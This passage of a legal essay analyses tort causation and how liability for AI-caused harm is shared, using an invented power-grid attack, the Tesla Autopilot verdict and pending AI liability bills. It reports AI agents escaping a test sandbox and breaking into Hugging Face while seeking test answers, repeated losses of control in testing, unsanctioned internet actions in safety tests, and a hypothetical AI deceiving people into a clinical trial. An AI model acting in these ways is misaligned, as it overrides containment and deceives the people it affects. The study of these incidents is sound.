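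C could raise a similar point. If the misuser had a forged identity good enough to pass any reasonable check, C's failure to check identity would not have caused the blackout. The victims would need to point to some other precaution, such as monitoring the agents, that would have exposed the attack in time.

### When another model would have served

Now suppose the misuser uses only A's model, although B's is on the same platform and equally unprotected. A argues that a safeguard would have been pointless because the misuser would have switched to B's.

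If that is true, A is not a but-for cause. Ramakrishnan describes a model as a but-for cause of a cyberattack if it enabled an attack that the wrongdoer would not otherwise have carried out. By that standard, every developer with a careless competitor has a possible defence. Under the NESS test, A is a cause because the process that disabled the grid ran through A's model. B's model took no part in that process, so B is not a cause and is not liable, however careless it was. This is preemption, and B is like the fire that did not reach the lodge in time.

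The defence is often weaker than it sounds even under the but-for test, because switching models takes time. Suppose the misuser would have needed two days to adapt the plan to B's model, delaying the blackout from Monday to Wednesday. A patient who died when their home ventilator stopped on Monday might have been in hospital by Wednesday. If so, A's missing safeguard was a but-for cause of that death, and A cannot escape responsibility for it by pointing to a later blackout that would have killed other people.

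However, software can switch between models almost instantly. If the misuser's program automatically sent any refused task to B's model, the grid would have failed at practically the same time with or without A's safeguard. Closer attention to timing does not help in that case, so the court has to trace the process that actually ran, as the NESS test requires.

A could also argue that it should not have to pay for a loss that would have happened anyway. In Wright's view, a defendant can use this excuse only if nobody would have been legally responsible for the other cause. That would almost never be true here, because any substitute attack would still have been the misuser's crime and, in this version of the case, would also have involved B's carelessness. The excuse would look more appealing if B had been careful and the misuser would still have tricked B's model. Without A's carelessness,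 the victims would then have had a claim only against the misuser, who cannot pay. A still could not use the excuse under Wright's rule, but its carelessness would have left the victims little worse off in practice.

A broader reason to reject the defence is that it would make each developer safer from lawsuits as its competitors became more careless. With five unprotected models, the victims would have no developer to sue. The existence of other models is more relevant to whether A was careless. If dozens of equally capable models were free to download without safeguards, one more safeguard might prevent very little harm, and a jury could weigh that against its cost. It would have no such reason to excuse A for omitting a safeguard that was cheap and effective.

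### Two missing precautions

In another version, only one team is involved, and it runs on A's model. Either A's safeguard or a check by C would have stopped it. A says that C should have caught the misuser, and C says that A's model should have refused the task.

A and C are each right that the other's failure was a cause of the blackout, but that does not help either of them. Either A's safeguard or C's check would have prevented the blackout on its own, so each failure was a but-for cause. Companies often protect dangerous systems with several layers of precautions, so this pattern will probably be common, and it needs no test beyond the but-for test.

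The case is harder when both precautions were needed. Suppose A's model should have alerted C when the agents began probing the grid, and C should have employed somebody to read the alerts, but neither did. Correcting only one of these failures would have changed nothing. This case has the same structure as that of the driver who never pressed the defective brakes, and it leads to the same disagreement. On Wright's view, A is the cause and C is not, because the missing alert comes first in the process. Fischer would say that the tests alone cannot establish which of them is the cause.

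In the original case, too, the developers could have prevented the blackout only if both A and B had installed their safeguards. That case is easier because the court does not have to imagine that B was careful. B's team sent its own commands to the grid, and the court can leave those commands out of the set, just as it can leave out the second campfire. The set still contains the attack by A's team, which was enough to cause the blackout.

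### Slight help and missing records

A model may contribute only a small part of an attack. Suppose B's team disabled the grid, and A's model only translated a page of the grid operator's manual for the misuser. If the attack used the translation, Wright's simpler version of the NESS test could count A as a cause, however small the help was. Section 36 could then relieve A of liability if the translation was a trivial part of an overdetermined harm. But if the misuser could not have proceeded without that page, A's help was a but-for cause of the blackout, and section 36 does not apply.

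In practice, A's better argument is that translating a manual is not careless. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. In another example, a model speeds up email, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software to more computers. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that either developer should be liable merely because its model made the crime possible. Both models could be factual causes, but a careful developer would have offered the same help.

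According to The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, argued that AI companies should not be blamed for criminals who use their technology, just as Microsoft isn't liable when a money launderer uses Excel. Critics answered that AI tools are different because they interact with users and express views of their own.

The comparison with a spreadsheet works for the translated manual but not for agents that plan and carry out the attack. The important difference is that a reasonable safeguard could have made the model refuse, which matters more than the model's ability to converse. Nobody knows of a feature Microsoft could add to a spreadsheet that would recognise dirty money without also obstructing honest bookkeepers.

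Missing records cause a separate problem. Suppose that only one team attacked and C kept no logs, so that, as with the two hunters, nobody can tell which party caused the harm. The team may have run on A's model or B's. If both models lacked the safeguard and the victims sue both developers, a court can make each developer prove that the team did not run on its model. This rule would not apply if A had installed a reasonable safeguard that the misuser might have got around, because only B would have done anything wrong. The victims would then have to prove that the team probably ran on B's model.

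It may also be unclear whether one team struck or both. That doubt could defeat the asbestos worker's claim, but it would not defeat the blackout victims' claims if A and B were both careless. If both teams struck, A and B are liable as sufficient causes. If only one did, both are liable unless one can prove that it did not cause the blackout, which neither can do without logs.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no logs of how people use the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can record how people use it, which helps victims prove causation. Ramakrishnan concludes that requiring this proof therefore rewards developers for publishing weights, the riskier kind of release.

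Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence law partly corrects this, because it may be careless in itself for a developer to choose the riskier release without a good reason. Strict liability provides no such correction. Even under negligence law, a finding of carelessness does not help a victim who cannot show that the developer's model was involved.

### Whether the misuser's crime releases the developers

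A and B may be factual causes and still not be liable. They can argue that a blackout someone else deliberately caused is outside the scope of their liability. Under the old "last wrongdoer" rule, that argument would have succeeded, and C could have made it too.

Modern courts are less willing to excuse the earlier wrongdoer. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they tend to treat misuse as an *intervening cause*, which ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability, only if that wrongdoer could not have foreseen it. AI companies would find it hard to claim that they could not have foreseen serious misuse, because they and many researchers have publicly warned about it. The purpose of the missing safeguard also counts against A and B, since it is meant to stop people from attacking infrastructure, just as a hotel's lock is meant to keep out intruders.

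In 2024 this was still a prediction. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 introduction for non-lawyers, covered misuse by third parties in a separate part of its negligence chapter. Van der Merwe and colleagues warned that some courts might refuse to hear claims over such misuse. Courts had shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society, though results differed by state.

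Ramakrishnan (2026) is firmer about the basic duty. Negligence law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to enable crimes that injure others. Courts sometimes make exceptions, but often refuse to when someone stole a dangerous thing from the defendant and the resulting harm was severe and highly foreseeable. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation possessing anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief who might use it to kill. By the same reasoning, a developer that stored a dangerous model carelessly could be liable for what a thief did with it.

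Ramakrishnan leaves open how much liability developers should bear for models they release on purpose, but he calls it indefensible to say they should bear none. He attributes that view to some people in the industry and cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. If courts adopted Ng's view, C would be liable for the blackout and A and B would not, even though C may have no way to change how the models respond.

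Ng's view is more persuasive when the company in the middle makes the mistake. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a copy of a model and carelessly adapts it to diagnose rare diseases, so a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. The original developer should not have to pay unless it had reason to expect such carelessness. A could therefore defend itself by showing that it had reasonably relied on C to screen customers, but not if it knew that C screened nobody.

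The type of release also matters. If A had published its weights, it would be in roughly the same position as Goldberg and Zipursky's fertiliser manufacturer, which had no dealings with the bomber. But if every command to A's team passed through A's own servers, A was supplying a service to the misuser throughout the attack and could have stopped, which is more like leaving car keys with a visibly drunk driver.

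Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, disagree with Ramakrishnan, who would decide most of these cases under negligence law. They think no single rule will suit all forms of AI, and would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the application and the kind of harm.

The choice could affect C in particular. Ramakrishnan notes that if a court treated A's model as a defective product, the ordinary rule would extend liability to every business in the chain of distribution. C might then be liable even if it had checked its customers carefully. But product liability applies only to things sold or otherwise distributed commercially, so it would not cover a model stolen from A's servers or one that A used only internally.

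The two articles agree that the opacity of AI models does not prevent liability. Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can judge whether a company behaved reasonably without knowing how its system reached a decision. Ramakrishnan makes the same point by comparing such cases to those about human error, which courts have always decided without understanding the human brain.

### Whether an agent's own action does

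Suppose there is no misuser. A customer of C asks a team of AI agents running on A's model to find out how much spare capacity the grid has, and the agents disable the grid while trying to get the figures. Nobody wanted this or told them to do it. A might argue that the agents' unexpected decision broke the chain of causation between the missing safeguard and the blackout.

A cannot blame the agents as it could blame the misuser, because an AI agent is not a legal person and no victim can sue it. The agent's decision is more like a machine failure, so A has to argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour.

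Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, shows how much whether a harm was foreseeable will depend on how the risk is described. Victims will describe it broadly, as the risk that an autonomous agent might hurt people, while developers will describe the exact sequence of steps that led to the harm, which is always surprising. Abungu reports that Weil and another legal scholar, Maarten Herbosch, would require only that the general risk or the category of harm was foreseeable.

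Abungu adds a reason for siding with the victims, arguing that models are unpredictable because developers chose performance and independence over designs that people can understand and control. Developers should therefore not be able to use the resulting surprises as a defence. On this view, judges should accept from the outset that autonomous agents may injure people through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Courts would examine the details later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and how far its liability extends. Weil would instead relax the test when the court decides the scope of liability.

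The claim that unpredictability is a choice goes too far if it means that developers could have built an equally capable model that people could fully understand, because nobody knows how to do that. Abungu's conclusion requires only the weaker claim that a developer who releases an agent it cannot predict has chosen to expose other people to that uncertainty. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would help the family of a patient who died in the blackout but not a shop whose frozen food spoiled.

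Developers may be reluctant to argue that nobody could have predicted their model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which a developer had said that its model's dangerous conduct was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In each case, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, answered the suit over the 16-year-old's death by describing its safety testing. Ramakrishnan expects that a jury would react badly to a developer arguing that it could not have predicted or prevented the conduct, and might even award punitive damages against a company that admitted releasing something it could not control.

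A California statute bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, courts were deciding case by case whether such autonomy was an independent cause, and without the bill a victim could lose the whole claim if a court decided that it was.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without anyone having told them to. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and the agents got out. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's account that its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking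 for the answers to the test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as part of a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable for failing to contain the worm.

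The causal structure is simpler than in the power grid case because no one misused the models, and OpenAI both built and ran them. About 700 agents took part, so the attack might well have succeeded without any particular one of them. OpenAI's responsibility does not depend on whether any single agent was necessary, because all the agents were its own.

On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that it was a story of AI systems running amok. It blames several failures by OpenAI:

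- It tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.
- It deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its public models have.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.
- It failed to notice the attack itself, and learned about it days later from Hugging Face.

The complaint traces these failures to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

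Some of these allegations are more useful than others for showing cause. If a sound testing environment would have contained the agents, the flaws in the actual one were a but-for cause of the break-in. If OpenAI would have stopped the tests after noticing the earlier escapes, its failure to notice them was another. The missing safeguards are more debatable, because a careful company might also remove them to measure what a model can do, provided it kept the model securely contained. The allegation about culture would be the hardest for a court to test, because there is no way to work out what the agents would have done if the culture had been just careful enough.

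The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Incidents before the attack would be good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen it, while later ones would show only that the danger continued.

In its suit, California argues that OpenAI has broken the state's Unfair Competition Law, in part by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a *public nuisance*, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. RAND's 2024 report devoted a chapter to public nuisance. California wants court orders making OpenAI change its practices, along with restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Because the suit is not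 a claim for damages by Hugging Face, the court could rule for the state without valuing Hugging Face's loss or dividing it among several causes.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may bear on what counts as reasonable care in the industry, but not on causation, because other laboratories' difficulties did not cause the break-in at Hugging Face. News reports up to 23 November, including The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), cover the filing of the suit but no answer from OpenAI in court and no ruling.

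## One AI catastrophe divided under each liability rule

Suppose the blackout in the invented power-grid case does $10 billion of damage and a court finds the misuser, deployer C, and developers A and B all liable. Each party's payment depends on the percentages of responsibility the jury assigns, the parties' assets, and the state's payment rule.

The calculations below use hypothetical figures. The jury assigns 40% of the responsibility to the misuser, 25% to A, 20% to C and 15% to B. The misuser has no money, C has $0.5 billion, and A and B can pay whatever they owe. The victims are blameless, and the calculations exclude insurance and legal costs.

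### Several liability

Each party owes its own percentage, but the misuser and C cannot pay in full.

| Party | Share | Owes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser | 40% | $4.0bn | $0 |
| A | 25% | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| C | 20% | $2.0bn | $0.5bn |
| B | 15% | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Total | 100% | $10.0bn | $4.5bn |

The victims are not compensated for $5.5 billion of their losses, which is the misuser's $4 billion share plus the $1.5 billion of C's share that C cannot pay.

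This result depends heavily on how harshly the jury judges the misuser. Jurors might easily assign 80% to someone who deliberately blacked out a region. If A, C and B divided the other 20% in the same proportions as before, the victims would collect only about $1.8 billion, even though the companies had behaved no better.

The victims would receive the same $4.5 billion in a state that imposes joint liability only on defendants who are at least 51% at fault, because nobody in this case reaches that threshold. If the state instead kept joint liability for financial losses alone, and $8 billion of the damage was financial, A and B would pay that $8 billion plus their combined 40% share of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $8.8 billion. C's money could add as much as $0.4 billion if it went towards C's share of the non-financial loss.

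### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $10 billion from A, or from B, whose share is only 15%. Contribution and reallocation then spread the cost among the companies:

1. C pays the $0.5 billion it has, which leaves $9.5 billion for A and B.
2. A covers its own $2.5 billion and B its own $1.5 billion, which leaves $5.5 billion.
3. A and B split that $5.5 billion in the ratio 25 to 15. A takes five-eighths, about $3.44 billion, and B takes three-eighths, about $2.06 billion.
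4. In total, A bears $5.94 billion, B bears $3.56 billion and C bears $0.5 billion.

The third step matters a great deal to whichever developer the victims pursue. Suppose they collect everything from A, and the state lets A recover only the others' own percentages. A gets $1.5 billion from B and $0.5 billion from C, and bears the remaining $8 billion. If the victims had chosen B, B would have borne $7 billion. With reallocation, the final division is the same whichever developer the victims choose.

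The misuser's percentage also no longer affects what A and B pay. If the jury raised it from 40% to 80% and kept the proportions among A, B and C the same, A and B would still pay $5.94 billion and $3.56 billion, because C would still run out of money and A's responsibility would still be five-thirds of B's. A therefore gains nothing by persuading the jury that the misuser was more to blame, but moving five percentage points from A to B would save A about $1.2 billion, compared with $0.5 billion under several liability.

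### When the misuser's share comes back to the companies

Even in a state with several liability, A, B and C might have to cover the misuser's $4 billion under the American Law Institute's rule on deliberate wrongdoers. Under that rule, a hotel with a broken lock has to pay an intruder's share. The victims would have a strong argument that the rule applies, because the missing safeguards were meant to prevent a specific kind of deliberate wrong.

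If A and B split the misuser's share in the ratio 25 to 15, A pays another $2.5 billion and B another $1.5 billion. The victims then collect $8.5 billion. They still don't recover $1.5 billion of C's share, because the rule reallocates only the misuser's share.

| Rule | A bears | B bears | C bears | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2.50bn | $1.50bn | $0.50bn | $5.50bn |
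| Several liability with the deliberate-wrongdoer rule | $5.00bn | $3.00bn | $0.50bn | $1.50bn |
| Joint and several liability with reallocation | $5.94bn | $3.56bn | $0.50bn | $0 |

Much of the litigation would therefore be about how to describe A's mistake. If A left out a safeguard against attacks on infrastructure, it could owe twice its own share. If it skipped a general reliability test, it could argue that it had not ignored any specific risk of crime. If that argument worked for A but not for B, B would have to pay the misuser's $4 billion as well as its own $1.5 billion. That is more than twice what A would pay, even though the jury thought A was more responsible.

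### What the Shapley value would charge

A court could ignore fault and use the Shapley value instead. The four parties can join in 24 orders. A makes the difference in only two of them, when it joins after the misuser and C but before B. A's share is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and B's is the same. The misuser and C have identical causal roles, so they split the other 10/12 and get 5/12 each.

The misuser and C owe about $4.17 billion each, and A and B owe about $0.83 billion each. Under several liability, the victims would collect only $2.17 billion, because the misuser and C owe five-sixths of the damages but have only $0.5 billion between them. Under joint and several liability with reallocation, A and B would bear $4.75 billion each. It is also hard to accept that C owes as much as the criminal it failed to catch by not checking its customers.

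The calculation has a stranger consequence when there are more developers. Suppose *n* developers release equally unprotected models, the misuser hires a team running on each, and any one team is enough. The developers bear the loss only in the orders where the misuser and C both join before every developer. The chance that one of those two comes first is 2/(*n* + 2), and the chance that the other comes second is then 1/(*n* + 1). The developers' combined share is therefore:

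2 ÷ [(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)]

| Careless developers | Combined share | Each developer's share | Each developer's part of $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $3.33bn |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | $0.83bn |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1/30 | $0.33bn |

With ten developers, the combined share is 1/66, so between them they would owe about $152 million of the $10 billion.

This result can be defended. With one unprotected model on the market, a safeguard on it would have prevented the blackout. With ten, the blackout would still have happened even if one developer had installed a safeguard, so each company's carelessness mattered less. C's check would have prevented the blackout in every version, and it seems reasonable to charge C more for being the last effective barrier.

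But the developers' combined share should not shrink for that reason, because their safeguards together would have prevented the whole loss, however many developers there were. As *n* grows from one to three, C's share rises from 1/3 to 9/20, although C did the same thing each time. A developer's bill also falls by three-quarters when a second careless company enters the market, which is hard to justify. A company might try to lower its bill by releasing several models through separate subsidiaries.

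One remedy is to treat the developers as a single party and then divide their share among them. The developers as a group would owe a third of the loss however many there were, and A and B would owe $1.67 billion each. Dividing the loss in proportion to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives the same result. The misuser and C each have a degree of 1. Each of *n* developers has a degree of 1/*n*, because the other *n* − 1 would have to install safeguards before that developer became decisive. The developers' degrees add up to 1 out of a total of 3, so together they owe a third of the loss.

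Grouping is the better choice here because the developers were substitutes for one another and made the same mistake. A court would still have to decide who belongs in the group, which would be harder if one model had planned the attack and another had only written some of the code. The court would also need to adjust the shares for fault.

### A real division: Tesla and a distracted driver

Tesla usually settles lawsuits over fatal crashes involving its driver-assistance systems before a jury can divide the loss. The one exception, according to the Chinese technology news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026), is a Florida case about a 2019 crash.

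George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee looked down for a phone while the car ran through an intersection at highway speed and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla argued the driver was entirely at fault.

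In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. If $42.6 million is 33% of the compensable loss, the total loss was about $129 million and McGee's share was about $86 million.

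The percentages had little effect on Tesla's total because punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of it, and the jury did not divide those between Tesla and McGee. If the jury had assigned Tesla only 20% of the responsibility and awarded the same punitive damages, the total would have fallen from $242.6 million to about $226 million. To award punitive damages, the jurors had to find gross negligence, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains as conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety.

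Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to roughly $23 million under a Florida cap, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Bloom refused in February 2026. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and business groups supported it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The IT之家 report, from September 2026, mentions no decision on the appeal.

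In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also took Tesla's side. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the award only if the court tripled Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, for a cap of about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million would be far more than the jury awarded.

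A single verdict, still under appeal, is weak evidence of how juries will treat AI developers. Tesla built the system and sold it to the driver, so it combined the roles of A and C. McGee was careless, while the misuser in the blackout committed a serious crime, so a jury might assign the misuser much more than McGee's 67%. Still, the jurors assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility even though McGee had stopped watching the road. Fortune (2025) reports that carmakers fear more verdicts like it.

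Under the Florida split, the misuser would bear 67% of the liability for the blackout and the three companies 33% between them. If the companies shared that 33% in the assumed proportions, A would owe $1.375 billion, C $1.1 billion and B $0.825 billion. Under several liability, the victims would collect $2.7 billion of their $10 billion.

### When the loss is larger than everyone's assets

So far A and B have been able to pay whatever they owed. Suppose instead that A has $4 billion and B has $2 billion. Several liability still yields $4.5 billion, since each developer can afford its own share. Joint and several liability yields $6.5 billion, which is everything the three companies have.

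If the blackout does $100 billion of damage, the victims collect $6.5 billion under either rule. A's 25% share is then $25 billion and B's 15% share is $15 billion, so several liability also takes everything they have. With these assets, the choice of rule makes no difference once the loss reaches $16 billion. Better percentages or a better causal test would not increase what the victims collect either.

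Weil makes a similar point in the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research. Joint and several liability raises the amount victims can recover by less than a factor of ten when a loss is too large to insure, and it has no effect when nobody is alive to sue or no court is working.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive to be careful, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability often makes this problem worse than negligence law does. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, or release it more profitably with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the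 developer had taken reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing. That gives negligence law an advantage for the largest risks, though the incentive depends on how well juries can recognise reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan points out that after a disaster, a developer expecting a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks in the years before the trial, hoping to earn enough to survive. If the gamble fails, the company loses nothing more, because the judgment would have bankrupted it anyway.

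### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes minor harm that could easily have been much worse, the victim could claim punitive damages based on the larger risk. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit participants honestly and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the deception, and a more capable system might have hidden the same tendency until it could do far more damage.

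If one catastrophe costing *H* happens for every *N* near misses, charging *H*/*N* in punitive damages for each near miss makes developers pay for the catastrophe in advance. The charge cannot usefully exceed *M*, the most that a developer or its insurer could pay, so the method works only for catastrophes that cost up to *N* × *M*. If *M* is $10 billion, punitive damages can cover losses of up to $10 trillion when there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion when there are ten. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that, with only ten near misses per catastrophe, developers would probably have too little incentive to prevent the most extreme risks.

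In a small version of the power-grid case, agents running on A's model black out one town and do $20 million of damage. Experts tell the court that one in every 1,000 such failures would become a $5 trillion catastrophe. The punitive charge is therefore $5 billion, which is 250 times the compensation and more than the $4 billion A has.

An American court could not easily make such an award today. Weil writes that punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct and that no court has based them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to remove these obstacles. The Tesla case shows how much the law would have to change. Three states object to punitive damages of less than five times what Tesla owes in compensatory damages, and Hanson Bridgett reports that the judge told the jurors not to award a sum that would financially destroy the company.

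The estimates could also be wrong. If the experts should have said one in 10,000, the right charge was $500 million. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the ratio, and each side would hire experts who favoured its number. Weil wants AI safety researchers to develop better methods for estimating these risks. A large award would also be a windfall for whoever happened to suffer the near miss, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

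More seriously, developers might prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophes. A company could train its agents to avoid small, visible misbehaviour but leave the underlying tendency in place. It would then pay less in damages, and the public would lose its warnings. Weil acknowledges this and would allow the punitive charge only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This limit is sensible, but the court would have to answer another difficult technical question to apply it.

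Some kinds of near miss may now be fairly common. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But Weil's scheme requires an injured person who can sue, and there is no such person when an escape does no measurable damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a better test, because it had an identifiable victim and because its cause, poor containment of capable agents, could also lead to something much worse.

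### What insurance can add

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get an affordable policy could not train or release the model. The insurer would in effect be a second, more cautious decision-maker, which would help if a company's leaders underrated the risk or did not expect to face near-miss claims.

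Insurers are currently moving to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of their requests to do so. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. If A had the same amount, its insurance would cover about 5% of the $5.94 billion it bears under joint and several liability.

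Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Insurance works by pooling losses that happen independently, so that premiums from many policyholders cover the few who have accidents. Thousands of unrelated businesses now run on the same few AI models, and one defect could harm all of them at once. An insurer that had sold policies to 10,000 such businesses might then face claims from all of them at the same time.

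CSIS therefore wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear power, with the government covering catastrophic losses above a layer of private insurance. It notes that the comparison is imperfect because reactors are few and in known locations, while one faulty model could cause losses in thousands of places under no common regulator. Weil objects to the nuclear scheme because it caps what operators owe. A cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but it weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

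AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes another way to find the money, a catastrophe bond. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the money becomes available to cover the loss, even if the developer can't pay. Regulators could make such a bond a condition of a developer's licence. The bond would cover only as much as investors were willing to risk.

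Insurers may also fail to make their customers more careful. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff showing that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. If AI insurance followed that pattern, compulsory cover would provide more money for victims but do little to reduce the number of disasters.

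### Whether regulation has to do this work

Van der Merwe and colleagues concluded in 2024 that tort law should support regulation but could not replace it. They pointed out that judges sometimes restrict liability for enormous losses because they think it unfair, which adds to the limit that a company's assets put on damages. A regulator can require precautions before anybody is hurt, whatever the developer's assets.

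Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejected that supporting role. In his view, regulators do not know which rules would make the most advanced models safe. Developers know more about their own systems, and would have a reason to use that knowledge if they had to pay for all the risk they created. A developer that followed the best practices of the day could still release something dangerous, because nobody has yet worked out how to make such models safe.

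Liability can also discourage developers from looking for that knowledge. Ramakrishnan argues that a company investigating its model's risks creates evidence plaintiffs can use against it, and a record of known dangers can expose it to punitive damages. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because an engineer's memo calling an incident a near miss might cost the company billions. The proposal would therefore need to come with a duty to investigate and report incidents, which is a form of regulation.

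Ramakrishnan's position has moved towards regulation. In 2024 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought these capabilities were emerging, and that the law had to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, with government officials or independent experts checking their work. Weil accepts that his scheme has a limit. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring a regulator to approve a model before its release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines.

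## Laws and bills that would set the division in advance

After the blackout, the victims would have to wait for courts to decide whose conduct was a cause, how far liability extended, and who must cover the shares of those who could not pay. A legislature could answer some of these questions in advance.

One such law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, is already in force in December 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the rules on defective products, is law but starts to apply only on 9 December. The U.S. Congress's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is pending. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), better known as SB 3444, stalled in committee.

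The other two, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* and *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), are model bills, templates with a blank for the state's name. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published them in July 2026.

| Text | Status | Causal phrase | Who may have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Law, in force | "autonomously caused the harm" (a defence it bars) | Whoever is liable under ordinary California law |
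| EU Directive | Law, applies from 9 December 2026 | "damage caused by a defective product" | Manufacturers, and sometimes importers and distributors |
| AI LEAD Act | Pending bill | "a proximate cause of harm to the claimant" | Developers, and deployers in limited cases |
| SB 3444 | Stalled bill | "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model" | Everyone except developers who meet its conditions |
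| Product Liability Act | Model only | "a proximate cause of the harm" | Developers, distributors and deployers |
| ARCH Act | Model only | "caused by a frontier AI model" | Developers |

### The excuse that California removed

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

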